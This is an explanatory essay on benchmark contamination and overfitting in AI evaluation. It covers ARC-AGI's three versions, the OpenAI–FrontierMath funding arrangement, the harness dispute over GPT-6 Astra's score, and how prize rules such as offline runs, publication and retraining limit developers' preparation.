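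ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool, but its policy sets no limit on how many versions a company may have tested. It promises to publish the score of an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, so the deadline doesn't apply to versions that are never released. A company could learn the scores of several candidates, release the best one, and leave the public with no record of the others. There is no sign that any company has done so, and ARC Prize could rule it out by publishing the number of versions it tested for each developer.

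### Publishing less

In their 2015 paper *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals less about the test set. The organiser scores every submission in private. If a submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, say 5 points, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. Otherwise the entrant sees only the old best score.

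With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions the entrant makes. The coin-flip attack mostly stops working, because the entrant needs to know whether each set of answers scored above or below 50%, and the Ladder hides nearly all of those results. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on submissions to a real Kaggle contest and found that the leading entries kept almost the same order.

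The Ladder is less helpful on a small test. With 100 items and 5-point steps, a variant that reaches 62% by luck can still appear on the leaderboard at 60%. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays close to the true best, with an error that grows no faster than

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. For 100 submissions, this expression is 0.45 with 100 items and 0.11 with 10,000, before multiplying by a constant. An error of up to 45 percentage points is hardly a guarantee. The method usually does better than its worst case, but an organiser with 55 games can't rely on the theorem.

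Another method is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and colleagues described in *Science* in 2015. The analyst can use a training set freely, while the organiser keeps a separate holdout set. Each time the analyst asks how well a model does, the organiser compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, the organiser reports only the training score, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the organiser reports the holdout score with random noise added, so that the answer doesn't depend much on any single item. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget, and once the budget is gone the organiser needs a new holdout set.

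Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random labels, which no model can predict better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary holdout set to choose variables got a model that seemed 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%.

ARC Prize already has the public and semi-private sets that this method needs, but the method also assumes that both sets come from the same source. With ARC-AGI-3, the scores could differ because one set's games are harder, and the organiser would keep using up its budget on differences that have nothing to do with overfitting. ARC-AGI-2's more closely matched sets would suit the method better.

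An organiser who can produce enough items for two private sets has a simpler solution. Developers choose their best variant using one set, and the organiser tests that variant once on the other. In the example with 100 variants, the expected score on the second set is 50%, because the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over. This works only while the second set stays unused, so it is better suited to a milestone that will be claimed once than to a leaderboard with a new entry every week.

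### FrontierMath

ARC Prize owns its test and decides what developers receive, but a developer, OpenAI, had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of original, very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept almost all of the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2%.

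Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath paper around the time of the o3 announcement to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until a LessWrong user pointed it out in January 2025. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until about the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew that an AI lab was providing money, but Epoch AI had not told them which one. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the arrangement.

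Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

Even a written promise not to train on the problems would have left a developer free to use them in other ways. A developer that has the answers can score every internal version of a model as often as it likes and keep the best one. It can also notice that its models are weak in, say, algebraic geometry and buy more training data on that subject. Neither practice involves training on FrontierMath problems, but both make the score a poorer guide to how the model would do on mathematics that nobody had targeted.

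Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 on 290 problems and found that it solved about 10%. OpenAI had announced its result for an earlier version of the model, using more computing power and an earlier set of 180 problems, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false.

To check for overfitting, Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 53 of the 290 problems. If OpenAI's models did much worse on these than on the other 237, that would suggest the solutions had helped. The check can detect only a large effect. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the two scores have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

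Epoch AI later added a harder group of problems, called Tier 4, and was open about OpenAI's role from the start. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of these problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. The model did far better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, which gives no hint of overfitting. But if the two groups were equally hard, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the withheld problems may well be easier. That difference in difficulty could hide a modest advantage on the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

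ARC-AGI-3 has the same difficulty with its public and semi-private games, and other developers' models offer a way round it. Google and Anthropic never had the FrontierMath solutions, so their models' scores on the two groups show how much harder one group is than the other. If their models also do better on the withheld problems, but by a wider margin than OpenAI's, access to the solutions may have helped OpenAI. Any organiser who knows which developers have seen which tasks can make this comparison. With only 20 withheld problems, though, measuring a small difference would take results from many models.

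In January 2026, Epoch AI also launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved research questions for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. There is no answer key to leak, and Epoch AI can publish the questions. But a developer can then see them and direct as much effort as it likes at a single problem.

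## What happened when AI systems passed the ARC-AGI tests?

AI systems have passed all three versions of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's o3 passed the first in December 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed the second in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score on the third in September 2026. The conditions against task-specific engineering became stricter with each version, partly because developers had found ways to prepare for the previous one.

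### ARC-AGI-1: practice on the public puzzles

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. Language models did badly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports scores of 32% for OpenAI's o1 and 53% for a program by the researcher Jeremy Berman that combined a language model with evolutionary search.

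On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of o3 had scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles, sampling 6 solutions per puzzle. In a second run, it sampled 1,024 solutions per puzzle, used about 172 times the computing power, and scored 87.5%, above the 85% that ARC Prize required for its grand prize.

ARC Prize limited runs on its public leaderboard to $10,000, and it accepted only the lower score. Even that decision depended on an estimate, because this version of o3 had no public price. ARC Prize's latest figures borrow the price of a later model, o3-pro, and come to about $27 per puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) instead estimated $200 and $20,000. At $27 per puzzle the first run cost $2,680 and met the limit, but at $200 it cost $20,000 and broke it. (ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.)

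The larger dispute was about training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected that people solve the puzzles without first practising on hundreds of them. In OpenAI's defence, Chollet and colleagues say the public training puzzles are meant to demonstrate the format and let a system learn the basic concepts that the test assumes.

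OpenAI had trained o3 on the test task, which ARC-AGI-1 allowed, and there is no sign that o3 had seen the semi-private puzzles. But Chollet wanted to know how a system handles things its developers had not planned for, and OpenAI had planned for the puzzle format, though not for the rule behind each puzzle. ARC Prize could not tell how much the training helped, because it had not tested a version of o3 without it.

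OpenAI had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI, but comparing that model with the earlier preview doesn't isolate the effect of such training. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, added image input, tuned it for chat and reduced the computing power available for each answer, and any of these could explain part of the drop from the preview's 75.7%. At high effort the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since the puzzles it failed to finish were also harder for other models. Only OpenAI could have isolated the effect, by testing the preview model with and without the ARC puzzles in its training.

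Chollet praised o3 as a real advance in adapting to new tasks but said it was not AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power. The released o3 scored 2.9% on that version at medium effort, and ARC Prize later recorded 6.5% at high effort.

### ARC-AGI-2: secret puzzles in a familiar format

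ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. By September 2026, scores had reached 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The main protection was keeping the test puzzles secret, and as far as anyone knows they stayed secret. But they were of the same kind as the public ones, so a developer who generated enough similar puzzles could prepare a model for most of the test without seeing any of it. Some competitors did this openly. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition, used large numbers of synthetic puzzles to score 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. *ARC-AGI-3* expresses the belief that something similar happened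 with the leading commercial models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

The published evidence for this comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each puzzle as a grid of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits when it shows the puzzles to people. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, and even someone who already knew the ten colours would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits correctly by luck.

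So Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC-AGI's colour code in training, and it recognised the format without a hint. This doesn't show that Google trained it for the test. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with code and discussions that use the same colours, and a model trained on much of the web would learn the code from those. Gemini's knowledge of the code is also no evidence that a secret puzzle had leaked, and it doesn't show whether Gemini had practised on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it raised the score.

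Exposure to ARC material in training text probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that had only been pretrained still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although their training text must contain plenty of that material. The difference comes from later stages of development, and could be due to practice on millions of similar puzzles or a general ability to reason. Developers add both through reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't easily tell which one raised the scores.

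### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games and no custom harness

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, it therefore made the private games different in kind from the public ones. It also excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard and moved them to a separate community leaderboard, where it does not normally check the scores. For ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, it had created a leaderboard category for harnesses and verified one from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

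On the official leaderboard, every model received the same few sentences of instruction and no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

ARC Prize justified the ban with an experiment on a harness that Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra built at Duke University. Each screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 64 × 64 cells, so the record of a game soon becomes too long for a model to process at once. The Duke harness stores the record and lets the model write Python code to search it for what matters. The team developed the harness with three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and the harness solved all three in about as many actions as people needed.

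ARC Prize then tried harnesses on the rest of the public games. With the Duke harness, as described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at zero on BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from a specially engineered harness on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% as a score on a known game.

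These two results don't really support that conclusion. TR87 is not one of the three games the harness builders worked with, and according to the same paper they had no access to the others at the time. Unless they knew the variant some other way, the harness helped enormously in one new game and not at all in another, as a useful but limited general tool would. The size of the gain is still a good reason to exclude harnesses when comparing models.

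Later results suggest that the idea behind the Duke harness works in many of these games. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for the best open entry by the end of June 2026, to a small model with a similar design. Faisal reports that in December, Fox and co-authors won first place for a paper on giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code. Neither award shows that the gains extend beyond games like ARC-AGI-3's, which they would have to do to count as progress in general ability.

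### Had the test made the models forget?

Even without a custom harness, some software has to show the model each screen and control how much of the past it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's version of this software had been holding OpenAI's models back. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI found two causes. First, the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of the public game VC33, so a model that played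 it equally well would have lost its first few screens before the end.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

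The experiment is convincing about Sol, although OpenAI ran it on public games and published only the combined effect of the two settings. It doesn't show that forgetting explained most of the low scores. Claude Opus 5 had to use the same software, and Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports that it reached 30.2% on the official leaderboard at about the same time.

Noqta also quotes Chollet on which additions are acceptable. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". Their effects on scores can differ greatly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games.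 When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which inflates the overall score a little. Even so, the purpose-built harness added 82 points, whereas general settings had added 25 to Sol's official result.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, through which the model can pass visible notes to itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows Astra's score on the 55 semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, with the cost of the whole run to the nearest thousand dollars.

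| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points. The adapter also cost less at every level. In runs where both harnesses solved the game, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

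In the standard scores, Astra oddly did worse with low effort than with none, which fits OpenAI's explanation from July. The Standard harness discards private reasoning but passes the visible reply on to the next turn, and a model that does no private reasoning may write more of its thinking in that reply. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't comment on the dip.

Under the Standard harness, Astra dealt with limited memory by writing notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, which controls moved them, and what Astra planned to do next. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models but thought Astra's notes were unusually precise.

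### Is the provider's harness task-specific?

OpenAI argues that the adapter is not specific to these games. It contains no strategy or game descriptions. Any developer who pays for the API can switch on the same settings, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex for long conversations. In the small print of its launch announcement, OpenAI states that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". It seems fair to add that human players also remember their recent thoughts.

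Critics focused on how people had used the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's announcement prints 99.9% and 7.8% side by side, with a footnote on the first. TNW also argues that an assembled system achieved 99.9%, not the model OpenAI sells. This objection is weaker because OpenAI sells the memory features too.

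A better reason for caution is that OpenAI found the two settings by studying why its model was failing this particular test. Changing the setup in response to those failures is a form of tuning, but two ready-made settings leave very little room to build in a solution, far less than Schema's detailed procedure for modelling a game. However, the adapter's contents are harder to inspect, because ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that OpenAI's servers carry from one action to the next.

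Results from a second company support OpenAI. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter. The gain of almost 48 points suggests that the standard setup lacks something current models need.

On balance, the provider's harness does not look task-specific. Measuring how much the same settings improve performance on other long tasks would settle the question. OpenAI says it has been surprised before by low scores on a public benchmark that turned out to discard reasoning, but it doesn't name the benchmark or give figures.

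The Standard harness remains useful for comparing companies, and it can change which one appears to be ahead. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. These scores can't show whether Fable has learned more about exploring unfamiliar games or just writes better notes to itself.

TNW reports that the magazine Fortune found five other figures in the announcement that changed after publication, and that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. Publishing the best run instead added only 1.3 points, so it matters much less than the choice of harness.

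### Had Astra practised on similar games?

With the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, so the improvement came from a change in the model rather than from either harness. ARC Prize counts heavy training on lookalike games as overfitting, so the most important question about the result is whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered this question publicly. In its launch announcement, it credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional work, but does not address training on games like these. The footnote about not targeting ARC-AGI-3 refers only to the two harness settings. ARC Prize does not raise the subject in its report on Astra. OpenAI did tell ARC Prize in December 2024 that it had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but gave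 few details.

Silence is weak evidence either way, but OpenAI certainly had the opportunity to practice on similar games. Astra launched a little over five months after ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI could have modeled new games on the 25 public ones, and ARC Prize's published game engine can run at 1,000 frames per second, so the game software would hardly have slowed large-scale practice.

Astra's other results don't settle the matter. If its gains had been confined to ARC-AGI-3, special preparation would be the natural suspicion. The announcement shows large gains over Sol on some unrelated tests and almost none on others:

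| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Transcribing printed string quartets | 19% | 84% |
| Scientific work at a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Transferring databases to new systems | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Artificial Analysis's combined index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Sol had little room to improve on the science questions, but that doesn't explain its result on the combined index. The pattern could come from a more capable model whose advantages are uneven, or from a developer that prepared separately for several kinds of work, including this one. OpenAI also chose which test results to publish.

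Astra's notes leave the same doubt. They record rules it worked out during play, so it was clearly learning about each game. But like the veteran player in the earlier example, it could have learned what to look for and how to write such notes from thousands of previous games.

Even if OpenAI trained Astra on a vast number of games resembling the public ones, the result would still show generalization across a broad class of small grid games, because ARC Prize deliberately gave the private games different mechanics and Astra completed nearly all of them efficiently. The result would be much less impressive if OpenAI had trained Astra on such a wide variety of invented games that few mechanics remained new, and only OpenAI knows what the training contained.

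### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

*ARC-AGI-3* had defined beating the test in advance as matching human action efficiency, on average, across private games that the system sees for the first time. Astra did this on the semi-private games with the provider's adapter, and ARC Prize says that it "clears this bar", but it did not do so with the Standard harness. ARC Prize had said in March that official scores would involve no harness. Whether Astra passed depends on what that rule means, which was still in dispute when the result came in.

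ARC Prize resolved this by publishing both scores. Its testing policy now keeps them separate and labels the harness for each result. ARC Prize says it does this because one score compares models under identical conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. Custom harnesses still belong on the community leaderboard, and ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

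ARC Prize's reasons for refusing to call Astra AGI do not depend on the harness. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system could do this. The games have fixed goals and respond to an action in the same way every time, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote after the Astra result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

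ARC Prize has now responded to two passes by building a harder test, and it is preparing a third replacement. The charge that this moves the goalposts is mostly unfair, because Chollet was already describing ARC-AGI as a research tool, not a decisive test for AGI, when o3 passed the first version. But anyone who wants a milestone for AGI can't simply use "passes ARC-AGI", because the people who made the test never agreed that passing it would show AGI.

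Chollet has offered a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Developers can't prepare for this as they could for a single test, because they can't train for a task that nobody has invented yet. But the criterion is awkward as a milestone, since people may fail to find such a task only because they haven't searched hard enough. ARC-AGI-4 may also not fit the criterion. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 with tasks that require genuinely new ideas, and many ordinary people might find those hard too.

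## What can the rules of a prize enforce?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize can't make the company disclose this. Prize organisers have more leverage over their entrants, because they can refuse to pay anyone who won't accept their conditions. They can insist on running the entrants' software themselves, on publication of the code, or on retraining a system from scratch.

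### Running the code offline

Since 2024, ARC Prize has held a yearly competition on Kaggle. Entrants upload a program and its model, and Kaggle runs them offline on puzzles the entrants have never seen. ARC Prize notes in its 2026 rules that this excludes any system that calls a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The program also can't look up an answer or send a puzzle back to its author, so ARC Prize doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise to delete the puzzles.

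Entrants still learn something from their scores, and Faisal reports that they made 98,208 submissions to the two Kaggle contests in 2026. The standings during the contest are therefore based on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, and only scores on the fully private set determine the winners.

Kaggle also limits computing power. For ARC-AGI-2, a program has twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) calculated in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that their version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, could produce about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per puzzle with o3, which nobody could do under these limits.

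However, the limit applies only to the test run, so a team can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand. The limit also rewards engineering to fit within it. ARC Prize had measured Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% without the time limit, whereas Nguyen and Trinh started at 26.81% with it. They raised the score to 44.03%, mostly by managing the time better, for example by starting a long first attempt at every grid before any second attempt. With a larger model, they ran short of memory and deleted 216 of the 512 specialised sub-networks in each layer, chosen partly by which ones the model used least on ARC training puzzles. A model cut down in this way may well be worse at other tasks.

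The third instrument is compulsory publication. In 2024 a team called MindsAI scored 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but did not publish its method, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Under the 2026 rules, entrants must publish before they receive their official private score, so they can't use that score to decide whether to keep a method secret. First prize for ARC-AGI-2 was $425,000, and the winner also had to give an interview.

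The publication requirement has a large gap, though. Entrants must publish the code they wrote, but anything they take from others only needs a licence that allows sharing. Most leading entries start from an open-weight model such as Qwen, and open weights do not reveal the developer's training data, which stays as hidden as it is in a closed model. If Qwen's developer, Alibaba, had included millions of ARC-like puzzles, an entrant could benefit without knowing it.

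### NVARC and the 2025 prize

Nvidia's team NVARC, which won in 2025 with 24.03%, relied on task-specific engineering and broke no rules. It trained its small Qwen3 model to output coloured grids, using 3.26 million examples that included synthetic puzzles and altered copies of them. During the contest run, the program also briefly retrained the model on each new puzzle's worked examples before answering, a technique called test-time training.

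Test-time training is easier to defend than the synthetic puzzles. A system that adjusts itself to a puzzle it has just received is learning during the test, which is what ARC-AGI is supposed to measure. The synthetic puzzles are ordinary tasks made to resemble those in the test. Nvidia presented the win as "a breakthrough in scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". The system was economical, at 20 cents per puzzle, but we can learn very little about AGI from a model that has been specialized to write grids.

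Because NVARC had to publish its work, outsiders can at least study how much the preparation helped. The released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. After they trained it further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, the average rose to 31.72%, and then to 33.06% when they used all four chips more efficiently. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the rest. No version trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one trained on real tasks.

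Adding more lookalike puzzles apparently no longer helped this model, perhaps because it had already seen millions, or because Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles were too unlike the real ones. Only 10% of their examples kept the grid the same shape, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. To find out what the original 3.26 million examples contributed, someone would have to retrain the model without them. Anyone with enough money and patience could do this for NVARC, but only OpenAI could do it for o3.

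### The 2026 competition

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that ARC Prize added ARC-AGI-3 to the competition in 2026 and gave entries nine hours on a single chip. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, a perfect score would win $700,000. There were also two rounds of milestone prizes, worth $25,000 to each winner, for teams that published their work partway through so that everyone else could build on it.

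Tufa Labs won the first round, which closed on 30 June, with The Duck. This program uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plays by writing and running Python code. An entrant called Reki came second with Google's open model Gemma, which receives pictures of the board and picks up to four actions at a time. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad came third with "forge", a similar but more configurable program.

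The published code shows how much of each entry was specific to the games. Reki's program has a hand-written rule that exploratory clicks should prefer small, button-like shapes in rare colours, which is a guess about how the designers draw their games. However, Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-made tools made its model worse, and Murad's best run had all of forge's extra machinery switched off. The rules allowed game-specific engineering, but at that stage two of the three winners did better with less of it.

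ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, so the $700,000 remains unclaimed. All the winning programs are open source and run offline, Faisal reports. (In March the terms had promised a $200,000 bonus to the first eligible solution above 85%. In the event, the four teams shared $150,000.)

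Better open models partly explain the rise from 24% to 91% in one year on such modest hardware. Nguyen and Trinh's scores rose from 33% with NVARC's model to 44% with Qwen3.8-27B and 56.67% with the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But Frieder reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with the same Flash-Next model and four chips. Among other things, Frieder's system has several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revise their answers. It also stores much of the model at three bits per number to save memory. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

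Two teams that started from the same model scored about 30 points apart, so much of the difference must come from what they built around it or trained into it. A score of 91% under these rules is excellent evidence that a published program can solve new ARC puzzles cheaply, but much weaker evidence about the general ability of the model it uses.

### Tasks that come after the deadline

ARC Prize has to guard its puzzles because they exist before the entries do. The K Prize, a contest for programming systems, collects entries before it builds the test. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for the first open-source system to solve 90% of its tasks, which are real problems reported in public software projects, like those in SWE-bench. Entries for the first round closed in March 2025, and the organisers built the test only from problems reported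 after that date. The entrants could no longer change their programs, so contamination was impossible, and nobody had to inspect any training data to rule it out.

Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a prompt engineer from Brazil, won the round with 7.5% and received $50,000. The best systems were then scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Konwinski said he did not yet know how much of the gap was due to contamination. The score may also have been lower because the contest excluded the strongest closed models, limited computing power, and penalised wrong fixes, which would lead a cautious program to skip most problems. To separate contamination from these other causes, the organisers could run the winning program on SWE-bench Verified, on the same machine and with the same scoring. If it also scored around 7.5%, contamination would explain very little of the gap.

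The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize uses newly written problems. The trading firm XTX Markets set it up in 2023 with a $10 million fund, half of it for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Smaller "progress prizes" run on Kaggle. For each of the first two, mathematicians wrote 110 original problems with whole-number answers. The organisers kept the problems off the web and used 50 of them to decide the result. A team from the group Numina won the first progress prize in July 2024 by solving 29 of the 50. A team from Nvidia, NemoSkills, won the second in April 2025 by solving 34 of 50 on a harder set.

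Writing new problems prevented contamination but did not discourage training on the test task. NemoSkills assembled 540,000 existing mathematics problems, many from an online forum for competition mathematics, and 3.2 million worked solutions to them. This is similar to NVARC's use of synthetic puzzles, but task-specific training matters less for olympiad mathematics, because skill at mathematics is useful in itself and practice on so many varied problems probably helps with much mathematics outside the test.

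The IMO Grand Challenge, which Daniel Selsam and several other researchers proposed in 2019, requires an AI to win a gold medal at the olympiad itself. The system receives each problem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and must return a proof in Lean within the time that human contestants get. It may not use the internet, and its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest. The release shows that the developers finished their work before anyone outside the olympiad's organisation knew the problems, and it lets others repeat the attempt. The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the same contest required only that the AI be built beforehand.

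In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Both systems worked in ordinary language and neither had been released, so they did not meet the Grand Challenge's terms. A system from Harmonic, a start-up, also solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, but it was closed too. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 that November and reported a gold-level result on the 2025 problems. The release came four months too late for the 2025 olympiad but in time for the next one.

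Experts could read the public proofs, so there is little doubt that the answers were correct. But readers could not find out how many attempts each company made, how it chose between them, or how closely it had prepared the system for olympiads. Meeting the release condition would have let other people run the same program once and see how well it did, though its training data might still have been secret.

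### Retraining from scratch

Organisers can only be sure of what went into a system if they train it themselves. MineRL, a series of contests built on the video game Minecraft, did this from 2019 to 2021. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which requires chopping wood, making a wooden pickaxe, mining stone, making a better pickaxe, and so on. Entrants submitted their training code. The organisers discarded the finalists' trained weights and used the code to retrain their systems from scratch.

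Each system could take at most 8 million steps in the game, about 111 hours of play, and had four days on one machine with a single graphics chip. It could learn from a dataset of about 60 million frames of recorded human play, but entrants could not use models trained on anything else. The organisers thus controlled both prior knowledge and experience, as Chollet wants a test to do, at least for the parts of a system that are learned.

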